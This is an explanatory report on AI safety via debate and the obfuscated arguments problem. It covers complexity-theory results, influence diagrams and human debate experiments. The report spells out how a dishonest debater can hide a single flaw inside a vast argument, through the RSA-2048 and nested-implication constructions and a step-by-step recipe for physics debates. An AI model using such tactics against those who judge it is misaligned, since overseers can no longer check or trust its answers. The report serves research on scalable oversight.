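# The obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate, and why influence diagrams of debate miss it

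## 2018 and 2019: debate before a weak judge, and the first influence diagram of it

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to answer questions that people cannot easily answer or check. Two systems argue before a human judge, who picks a winner, and the verdict serves as the training reward for both. The judge may know far less than the debaters, but the hope is that the judge can still tell who is right, because each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

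The obfuscated arguments problem is one way that hope can fail. A dishonest debater can sometimes build an argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, though neither they nor the judge can find the faulty step with reasonable effort. Researchers found the problem in debates between people in 2019 and 2020. By then, researchers had already described debate using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They had also drawn an influence diagram of debate, a graph of what each participant controls, sees and stands to gain. Neither description includes the problem.

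### The debate game

Most methods of aligning an AI system with human wishes need people to supply the training signal, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the limits of what people can provide. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, for the system to imitate. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a simulated robot, but people can recognise a good one, so the system can learn from their ratings. An answer to a hard question, however, may contain a flaw too subtle for any rater to notice. One could train a system to point out flaws, but its objections may also be flawed, and somebody would then have to object to them. In debate, the objections continue until they reach a statement that the judge can assess unaided.

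Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the debate and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to reward the agent who said the most useful true thing. The debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same. After training, the debate is optional, because a system that has learned to open with defensible answers can simply state one. In this report, Alice is the debater who proposes and defends an answer, and Bob is her opponent.

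Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add, Bob wins. The debate leaves out Bali's beaches and Alaska's mild summers by design. The possible arguments about a question form a tree, with a branch for every reply either side could make, and a debate follows one path through it. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree only because a good debater would have chosen any branch where she could win.

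Irving and colleagues base their whole approach on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. They hope that, if the claim holds, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing strategy alone).

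A year later, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which called for experiments on human judges, restated the claim as a hypothesis about optimal play and discussed how it could fail. The judge might be too weak. Debate would amplify whatever the judge brings to it, so a judge above some threshold of ability would overcome biases with the debaters' help, but the debaters would exploit the biases of a judge below it. The debaters might also be bad at predicting which lines of argument win, which would make the answers worse. But if the two sides were reasonably well matched, one could still hope that misleading the judge would be a losing strategy.

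The 2018 proposal relied on the same safeguard: Irving and colleagues wanted to run both debaters on the same network weights, because an Alice much stronger than Bob might tell lies that he could not refute. Obfuscated arguments were bad news because they turned out to let a debater lie successfully to an equally strong opponent.

The proposal included one machine experiment, on handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a digit. Two debaters saw the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the true label and the other for a false label that it had to announce in advance. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to announce a label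 first, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

This result is encouraging, but it concerns a rather different difficulty. The debaters had more information than the judge, because they could see pixels that the judge could not. Irving and colleagues say that they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". Both debaters also had enough computation. With 10,000 trial playouts per move and full access to the judge, a standard tree search can play a six-move game almost perfectly.

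### One recursive debate, step by step

Debate becomes powerful when it is recursive, meaning Alice must break her claim into smaller claims and Bob chooses which one she defends next. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, and a small version of it illustrates every move.

Alice says there are seven primes below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), so her claim is false. The judge can add, and can test one number for primality, but doesn't have time to check the whole range.

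The rules require Alice to split her claim at the midpoint. She claims that four of her seven primes are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. The judge checks that four and three make seven. Since the total is false, at least one of the two parts must be false, and Bob has to say which. The lower half does contain four primes, but the upper half contains only two, so Bob picks the upper half. Alice splits again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks the second group, where 13 is the only prime. She now claims one prime among 12 and 13 and another among 14 and 15, and Bob picks 14 and 15. Alice must say which of these is prime. She says 15, Bob challenges it, and the judge finds that it is divisible by three, so Alice loses.

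Each of her splits is a decomposition, which replaces a claim with subclaims whose answers settle it. The claim about 15 is a leaf, a subclaim simple enough for the judge to check directly. The debate took four rounds for sixteen numbers, and each doubling of the range adds one round. The range of all numbers up to 200 bits holds about 10⁶⁰ candidates, but the debate lasts only 200 rounds, and the judge does 200 additions and one primality test. If Alice had told the truth at the start, she could have made true claims about both halves in every round, and any leaf Bob led her to would have been one where she was right.

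The same halving works for a long simulation. Alice gives the final state and the state at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains a false step, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues warn that this fails when the simulation contains random noise, because Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible on its own but the final result is wildly improbable. Bob then has no false step to point at. This differs from an obfuscated argument, which does contain false steps. But the 2018 paper already describes a case in which examining a single step does not reveal what is wrong with the whole, and it leaves that case unsolved.

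Outside mathematics, the subclaims are sentences. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe a debate over a large change to a piece of software. Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input, and Alice, who wrote the code, defends it by tracing the function step by step. Bob picks the step that calls an outside library and denies that the library behaves as she says. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge settles the debate by looking up the version number, without having to read the code.

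### What a weak judge can decide

How far can this go? To get an exact answer Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a question and the statements about it and returns true or false. H has to run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of what it reads. Computer scientists use this as the usual stand-in for "feasible". Three classes of yes-or-no problems then come into play:

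- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

Each class contains the one before it. PSPACE includes tasks such as finding perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns, or running a simulation for an exponential number of steps when its state stays small.

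A judge who answers alone can handle P. If Alice can make one statement x to support her answer, the judge can handle NP, since x can be the proof. If Bob can then reply with y, Alice wins only when she has some x that survives every y. Logicians write "there is" as ∃ and "for every" as ∀, and each further statement adds one such symbol to the formula for when Alice wins.

| Statements in the debate | What the game settles | Class | Training method it resembles |
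|---|---|---|---|
| none | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| one, by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| two, by Alice and then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, a level above NP | two-round games |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | games of variable length |

The last row is the theorem. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof takes only two lines because it relies on the textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a formula of the kind in that row. Alice chooses the values that follow each ∃, Bob chooses the values that follow each ∀, and H evaluates the result. Alice has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false.

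Later work calls these two halves completeness (a debater can successfully defend a true claim) and soundness (an opponent can defeat a false one).

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the mathematical idea of all-powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier was already present in 1981 work on alternating Turing machines, an abstract model of computation. The proposal to train AI systems on it was new.

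The result for the judge has since improved. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to read. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of bits. The judge therefore does very little of the work, and the debaters do the rest.

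### Where the proof needs unlimited debaters

The symbol ∃ means that a winning move exists. Neither the formula nor the theorem accounts for the computation needed to find it. Suppose that each of n moves in a debate is a single bit, so that there are 2ⁿ possible debates. To be sure of the right first move, a debater must in general know how the game would end after each of the two options, which is the same kind of problem again. Irving and colleagues openly assume that the models have arbitrary computational power and that the supervision signal is the only limit.

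In the prime-counting debate, the assumption applies to both players. With numbers of up to 200 bits, an honest Alice must state exactly how many primes lie in each half of the range, then in each quarter of the half Bob picks, and so on. The best method Irving and colleagues knew takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10³⁰ here. Bob must pick a half whose count is false. He picked correctly in the example with numbers below 16 because he could count the primes himself.

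If Alice knows the full count and Bob does not, she can keep one half of every split correct and put the whole error into the other. If Bob guesses, he has an even chance of picking the half with the error in each round, so his chance of still following it after 200 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰⁰. Knowing from the start that her total was wrong would not help him, because he needs to know where the error is.

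That is a contest between unequal debaters, which the shared weights would rule out. If Alice can't count the primes either, she does badly at this game, because her invented figures for both halves will almost certainly be false and Bob can challenge either one. The theorem doesn't show that an equally ignorant Alice would do badly on every question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes the gap in similar terms. The original framework assumes an honest debater who can simulate an exponential number of steps. It leaves open whether real systems could carry out the protocols (the rules of a debate, including how the verdict becomes reward), and whether a dishonest debater gains an advantage once computation is limited.

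Irving and colleagues acknowledged these limits in 2018. They called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical learning algorithms to achieve all of PSPACE. Near the end of the paper, they note that the theory assumes limited judges who never make errors and debaters with unlimited computation. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, adds that there is no guarantee that self-play will reach optimal play or correct statements. In 2025, the prover-estimator paper, which Irving co-wrote, called the assumption of unbounded debaters too strong.

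Irving and colleagues correctly read the theorem as a statement about what debate can achieve at best, which implies that if debate fails, the weakness of the judge need not be the reason. But their central claim is about how hard it is to lie compared with refuting a lie, and a theorem that assumes unlimited computation cannot make that comparison.

### Influence diagrams

The second description of debate uses an influence diagram, a decision analysis tool from the 1980s. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind used these diagrams to study what AI systems have an incentive to do. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the definitions. Elizabeth Barnes, a co-author, wrote up the obfuscated arguments problem the following year.

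An influence diagram is a set of nodes connected by arrows that never form a loop. Each node stands for something that can turn out in different ways. The outcome of a chance node depends on its causes, with certain probabilities. An agent chooses the outcome of a decision node. A utility node holds a number the agent wants to be high. In a causal influence diagram, an arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second.

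Arrows into a decision node are information links. They show what the agent knows when it decides, and the agent can base its choice only on that. *Agent Incentives* (2021), a later treatment of the same formalism, calls the nodes where these arrows start "observations".

The running example in the 2019 paper is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. Calorie intake is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. Arrows run from calories and activity to fitness, because fitness depends on both, and from activity to step count. The program cannot observe activity, but it receives the step count from a fitness tracker, so the diagram's only information link runs from step count to calories. Even without numbers, the diagram shows that the step count is useful to the program only as a proxy for activity.

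The graph consists only of nodes and arrows. A model adds the possible values of each node and, for every node except the decisions, the probabilities of those values given the node's causes. The agent makes its decisions according to a policy, which assigns a probability π(d | pa) to each choice d for each combination pa of observations. Together the model and the policy determine how likely every outcome is, and hence the expected sum of the utilities. A policy is optimal if it makes this expected sum as large as possible compared with all other policies, regardless of how long any of them takes to compute.

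### The debate diagram of 2019

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses such diagrams to represent the main safety proposals of the day in one notation, so that readers can compare them. Debate is among the proposals for question-answering systems. The debate diagram contains the user's question Q, a series of statements by each of two systems, the user's judgement J, and a reward R for each system that depends on J. Colours show which decisions and rewards belong to which system.

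The published figure has several statements per debater. Under the 2018 rules, the debaters take turns and hear each other, so each later statement would have information links from the earlier ones. For many purposes, a condensed single-step diagram is enough. In it, each debater's whole argument is one decision, and the verdict follows immediately.

| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
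| Q, the question | chance | none |
| A¹, Alice's argument | decision, Alice | Q (information link) |
| A², Bob's argument | decision, Bob | Q (information link) |
| J, the judgement | chance | Q, A¹, A² |
| R¹, Alice's reward | utility, Alice | J |
| R², Bob's reward | utility, Bob | J |

If Bob argues second, the diagram has one more information link, from A¹ to A². According to Everitt and Kumar's paper, modellers are usually free to merge or split nodes, trading detail against a view of the big picture. The single-step diagram does lose detail. In the prime-counting debate, Bob only made a choice after each of Alice's splits, and the diagram merges all of those choices into the one node A².

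The judge is a chance node, despite being a person, because the judge has no reward in this game. Kovařík and Carey made a similar choice later the same year in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which presents a game-theoretic model of debate. Their model treats the judge as a fixed part of the rules that helps determine what the debaters may say and how much reward they receive.

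The DeepMind researchers wanted their diagram to show that debate can reward a system as soon as the user has judged, without waiting to see how its advice turns out. Their example is the question of how best to deal with climate change if we want a healthy climate in 100 years. Following a system's advice for a century and then rewarding it based on the results would be far too slow for training, and bad advice would be harmful. The debate diagram, as they describe it, therefore has no node for the state of the world or for the correct answer, and an argument can affect the reward only through the judgement.

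Everitt and colleagues think that the setup gives the user "a powerful way to poke holes in any suggested answer", but they concede that nothing guarantees that the winning answer is correct. This is because the rewards depend on J, and any connection between J and the truth depends on how people judge and how well the debaters argue, neither of which is specified in the graph.

The notation does work well for failures whose cause appears as an arrow in the diagram. Suppose a system predicts share prices and is rewarded when its forecasts come true. If traders trust it, a forecast that a company's shares will be worthless may itself bankrupt the company. The diagram shows this danger as a path of arrows from the forecast to the state of the world and then to the reward. A known repair is to reward the system according to what would have happened had nobody read its forecast, which removes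 the path. Formal tests can detect incentives of this kind from the graph alone.

Everitt and colleagues draw no arrow for limits on an agent's thinking. They adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, treating a system as an agent pursuing its reward wherever doing so predicts its behaviour well. The agent in their diagrams also "knows" the framework it is in. They add that this stance is not always the most useful one, and that bounded rationality, the condition of an agent that cannot work out everything its information implies, is among the concerns that "do not show up prominently" in such an analysis. They make this remark about all of their diagrams and do not apply it to debate, where it would matter most.

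The paper also covers recursion only briefly. Two of the other proposals in the paper use earlier systems to help train later ones, and Everitt and colleagues tried drawing the earlier systems as separate agents. They found that this complicated the diagram without adding much insight, and they regarded recursion as an implementation detail, which is reasonable for a comparison of incentives.

Kovařík and Carey's model goes further than the diagram because it includes the true state of the world. This state is chosen at random at the start of the game, and both debaters see all of it. The "debate error" measures how far the winning answer is from the correct one, and Kovařík and Carey ask when optimal play brings this error to zero. In the simplest version of the game, the debaters take turns revealing facts about the world to a judge who can take in only a limited number. If the answer depends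 on no more facts than one debater has turns, the correct answer wins, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. With fewer turns, the correct answer is not guaranteed to win.

These debaters see the entire world and play perfectly. After defining the game, Kovařík and Carey list some natural extensions, including a debater who observes the world only imperfectly. In an influence diagram, that debater would have one fewer information link. They do not list a debater who observes the world fully but cannot work out what follows from the observation.

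## 2019 and 2020: human debates turn up flaws that nobody can locate

Human experts are often debaters of this kind. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began running debates between people. The main researchers were Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with the example of a physicist paid to answer questions. If a layperson sets the pay by how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy or wrong ones. Rules that get honest answers from the physicist might also work on an AI system that knows more than its supervisors.

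### Physics puzzles and lay judges

In each debate, one expert honestly defended the correct answer and another defended a clearly worse one. The questions came mostly from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.) The judge could see the whole question, unlike the image classifier in the 2018 experiment, but didn't understand the physics.

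At first the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, and the team then tried very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. So the researchers stopped comparing averages and set a simpler target, which was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They ran debates, looked at how the dishonest side was winning, wrote a rule to stop it, and tried again.

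By August 2020 the rules seemed good enough for outsiders to attack. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes advertised for people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed that a dishonest strategy should win. Trained honest debaters could earn $30 an hour. To qualify, judges had to answer all five questions of a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which selected for people who were attentive but ignorant of the subject. Barnes expected honest debaters to win if they understood the answer and had some practice. Four months later, in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they could not fix.

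### The tricks, and a rule against each

The simplest trick was to evade questions. In one free-text debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked a new one. A judge has trouble tracking which objections a debater has answered. The honest side often couldn't steer the debate back to the weak point in the dishonest argument.

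The team responded by dividing debates into structured rounds, like the prime-counting game but in ordinary language. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims, then objects to parts of the other's argument. One of the disputed claims becomes the only topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Alice can also mislead by making true claims that together suggest something false, which leaves Bob no false claim to pick. The rule against this, called meta-debate, adds a question to every round: given the claims made so far, which answer is better? Bob can choose that question as the next topic and explain why the claims don't support her answer. The researchers also stopped asking judges whether claims were true, because people can argue forever about whether "The King of France is bald" is true or false. Judges instead chose the better of two answers.

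Structured rounds also made it easier to exploit ambiguous terms. Suppose Alice argues that when the air escapes from an iceberg, its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. The water would spill over if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, but the combined displacement doesn't increase. Whichever step Bob challenges, Alice can choose the meaning that makes that step true. Bob struggles to explain the switch in 250 characters to someone who doesn't know what displacement is.

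Cross-examination takes this freedom away. Bob can question a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made a statement. He asks the copy several times whether she meant the ice alone. The copy doesn't know which step he is attacking, so it can't tailor its answer. If it always gives the same meaning, Bob challenges the step that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, he shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised substitutes for human debates. In one, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered on the debater's behalf.

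In theory, cross-examination also raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. Because a copy answers without knowing how the debate continued, Alice in effect commits at the start to a complete set of answers, even one too long to write down, and Bob can ask for any line of it.

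Someone also has to decide which disputed claim the debate examines next. The judge can't do it well, because a layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of mistakes can't tell which accusation to pursue. If a random debater chooses each time, a dishonest one can keep returning to the same question, and the debate never reaches a leaf. The researchers therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. Barnes explained the reasoning in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times to reach it and then win them all back, while a dishonest debater has no real mistake to reach and only loses points.

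Two more rules deal with uncertainty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. If the forecast closer to the outcome wins, Alice wins 98% of the time by exaggerating. Instead of declaring a winner, the team used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters expect their best score when they state their real probabilities. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, Alice beats Bob by about 0.02 when the claim is true but loses to him by about 5.3 when it is false, so on average she scores about 0.09 less than he does.

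The other rule, conditioning, covers claims that depend on each other. Alice's argument may need both A and B, and Bob may know that they can't both be true but not know which is false. If he rates them separately, he has to give each 50%, and neither looks bad. Under conditioning, he rates B assuming A is true, so he can give B 0%.

Most of these rules give the honest debater more ways to use what he knows about the flaw. The payment rule even assumes he knows where it is.

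### What survived the rules

The team had already seen debates in which the honest debater couldn't locate the flaw. Barnes once played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite the Bernoulli principle, that faster-moving fluid has lower pressure, to argue that the pressures differed and so the distances did too. In the honest role, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't point to the bad step. A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler. The team didn't want to depend on that, because it would mean asking a layperson to weigh two large arguments, which is the task debate is supposed to avoid.

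Barnes and colleagues called this the long computation problem, and they gave a counting example in which Alice can beat Bob although she knows no more than he does. Suppose both debaters can count exactly in short intervals, have a good rule of thumb for long ones, and know the true total for the whole range. Alice claims eight more than the true total. At each split she uses the rule's estimates and spreads the excess evenly over them, so that neither half looks worse. Bob has to guess which half to pursue, and each guess excludes about half of the remaining errors. If the rule of thumb adds few errors of its own, then after 20 rounds the chance that his interval still contains even one error is about 8 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 131,000. When the interval is short enough to count, Alice's figure for it is almost certainly right.

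By December 2020 the researchers had a sharper description. In an obfuscated argument, as Barnes and Christiano define it, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and three conditions hold:

- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that no simple way of searching through it is likely to turn up a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so Bob can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

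A judge who distrusted every argument that fits this description would also distrust some honest ones. An honest argument can also be very long and depend on so many steps that a few errors anywhere would ruin it. A dishonest Bob can then claim that it contains errors but that he can't find them.

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is wrong | The conclusion is right |
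| Flawed steps | A few among very many | None, though a few would be fatal |
| Bob's objection | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it |
| Result of checking one step | Almost always correct | Always correct |

Barnes and Christiano add another condition, which later proposed solutions try to remove. The honest debater must be unable to convince the judge that the other side would have found a flaw if there were one. If Alice could show that her argument is easy to search for errors, Bob's failure to find one would count in her favour. She may be unable to show this because it isn't true, because she doesn't know whether it's true, or because she knows it only through an intuition built on many similar cases, which she can't convey in a debate.

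### A number with no factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has published. A common kind of encryption relies on numbers like this being hard to factor. The example still works. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents found cheaper attacks on 1024-bit keys, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

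Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Both debaters know she is wrong, because a primality test can show that a number has factors without finding them. Alice picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and that it has none above X other than itself. At least one of these two claims is false, but Bob can't say which, because Alice chose X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two are equally likely to be true.

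If Bob could reliably say which half contains the factor, he could factor the number. The smaller factor is below the square root of RSA-2048, which is about 1,024 bits long. Each correct choice would halve the remaining range, so after roughly a thousand choices he would have the factor. Since nobody knows how to find it in practice, Bob has to guess, and would need to guess right about a thousand times in a row. Otherwise the debate ends at a short range that contains no factor, the judge confirms this by division, and Alice wins.

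Now suppose Alice tells the truth and claims that the number is composite. She presents the result of the primality test and proves in two steps that the test works. The first step is that a lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test never wrongly calls a number composite. Bob, who is now the liar, says that one of the steps must be wrong but that he can't tell which. If the debaters keep expanding either argument, they reach a statement that one of them calls certain and the other calls very probable. The judge learns little from checking it, because such statements are always true in Alice's honest argument and almost always true in her dishonest one.

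### One false leaf at any depth

The other example needs only logic. It shows how Alice can keep an error from multiplying as she splits her claims. She wants to defend a false claim F. She chooses a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and argues:

1. A
2. A ⇒ F (A implies F)

An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false if A is true, and true if A is false. So exactly one of her two claims is false, and either is equally likely to be the false one.

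If she now supported A with an arbitrary B and B ⇒ A, she might use a false B to support a true A, and create a needless second error. Instead she picks two further even-odds statements, B and C, and splits her claims like this:

- For A: B ⇒ A, and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.
- For A ⇒ F: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F), and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

Both splits follow one pattern. To defend a claim P, she picks some Q and asserts Q ⇒ P and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P. If P is true, both are true whatever Q is. If P is false, then Q ⇒ P is false when Q is true, and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P is false when Q is false. A true claim therefore gets two true supports, and a false claim gets exactly one false support. The four leaves work out as follows:

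| A | Other statement | The one false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| true | C true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| false | B true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

Each row has a chance of one in four. Alice can keep splitting the argument for as long as she likes. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, and after twenty there are more than a million, but only one is false in either case. Bob is certain that an error exists and knows exactly how the argument works, but this doesn't help him find the false leaf.

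The construction depends on Bob being a bounded debater (one with limited computation). If he could find out whether A is true, he would know which half to attack. One more such fact at each level would lead him to the false leaf, so twenty facts would be enough for a million leaves. An unlimited debater knows all of these facts, so the 2018 guarantee remains correct, but it does not protect a bounded debater.

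### The same recipe in physics

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for applying this idea to real debates, which don't consist of nested implications. Alice looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim has to be substantial enough to help support her answer if everyone assumes it, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, and repeats the process for whatever Bob challenges.

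Because the subclaim has a 50% chance of being true, Bob risks helping Alice whichever part of her argument he challenges. If he challenges the subclaim and it is true, Alice defends the truth for the rest of the debate. If he challenges the step from the subclaim to her answer, the conditioning rule makes both sides assume that the subclaim is true. If it is false, Alice can now reason from a false assumption. After many rounds, she either has a true claim to defend or has collected so many false assumptions that she can support almost anything.

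The researchers built such argument trees for puzzles about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws except checking every node, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake. Such arguments seemed possible to them for all the physics questions they had been studying.

They also wrote out parts of honest arguments as trees for comparison. Two of these trees had about 30 nodes with less than half of each expanded. At the leaves, the honest and dishonest debaters disagreed by at most a few percentage points, such as roughly 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement about physics to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect. In another honest tree, they found a node at which the honest debater would probably have lost.

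An obfuscated argument isn't the reason anyone actually holds the belief, but that doesn't reliably distinguish it from an honest argument. An honest expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts and instinct, then has to construct a longer argument for the judge that doesn't match her real reasoning either.

### What bounded debaters can establish

Checking one path through an enormous argument can justify trusting the rest only if Bob can choose a path that leads to the flaw. If he can't, his choices are no better than random checks, and the judge should trust an argument only when random checks would be enough to find a flaw in it.

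Random checks may be enough if the argument is small or robust. A thousand checks can cover every leaf of a thousand-leaf argument, but they have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a single false leaf among a million. An argument is robust if its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. If it takes errors in 1% of the leaves to overturn the conclusion, 500 random checks will find at least one error in a bad argument more than 99% of the time, however large the argument is.

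Barnes and Christiano state the limit in terms of complexity theory. If the debaters run in polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions about problems in the class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computation, gives Arthur a single written proof. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and may flip coins, for example to decide which parts to check. A problem is in MA if some proof will very probably convince Arthur whenever the answer is "yes", and no proof is likely to convince him when it is "no". MA is like NP, except that the checker can use randomness and has a small chance of error. It lies inside PSPACE, which lies inside NEXP.

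The drop from NEXP to MA is large because the more powerful classes depend on arguments far too long to write. A polynomial-time debater can write only a polynomial-length argument, and someone must be able to check it. Like the 2018 classes, these are an analogy, but Barnes and Christiano thought the loss mattered in practice. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they couldn't, in reasonable time, write out an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. Their reasoning relies on expert concepts and becomes very long when written without them.

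The same problem affects iterated amplification, which Christiano proposed earlier. In amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, a model answers them, and a new model learns to imitate the person and the old model working together. Repeating this should produce a model that imitates a huge tree of people dividing up the work. The counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that contains questions the model can't answer. One can't always tell a bad tree that gives a wrong answer from a good tree that gives a right one without unpacking the whole tree. Amplification has no dishonest debater trying to win, so a bad decomposition would have to arise in some other way, but it would still lead to a wrong answer.

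### How much the debates proved

Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that Irving and others had raised the problem years earlier, and say their only new observation is how often a dishonest human debater can create it in ordinary language. That frequency is their impression, as they published worked trees and a description of their experience but no failure rate, count of judges deceived, or comparison between debates with and without the tactic. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these trees, the reply was "not systematically".

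Barnes said in the interview with Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and judged that a practised debater could probably produce them at will. The team had not shown this robustly, and Barnes didn't think other people necessarily had to believe it. So the trees are good evidence that such arguments exist outside cryptography and logic, but much weaker evidence that they would usually win. The experiments could also have understated the danger, since AI systems might be better than people at constructing obfuscated arguments.

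In *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, a January 2021 issue of an alignment research newsletter, Rohin Shah took the problem seriously but wasn't sure it would arise in practice. Shah thought existing techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with it, but was very confused about how the two would interact.

Barnes and Christiano themselves raise the objection that nobody would confuse the two arguments in the RSA example. Finding an error in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number, and the honest debater could probably convince the judge of that. Bob's failure to find an error in the proof would then be evidence that it has none, while his failure to find a factor would mean nothing. For this reason, they doubt that the example would cause trouble in a real debate. They base their case on the physics trees, where the difference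 is harder to see, and on the history of mathematics, in which experts have accepted some faulty proofs for years. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, one might become suspicious of someone who avoided an argument from energy, which is usually simpler. In quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea which strategies were reasonable, and a lay judge is in that position with every subject.

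One reader of *Debate update* proposed letting the honest debater start a debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. The reply called this the obvious next step but explained why it might fail. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will stay clean. The feeling may be right, but it comes from having solved many problems, and there may be no chain of steps behind it that a judge could follow.

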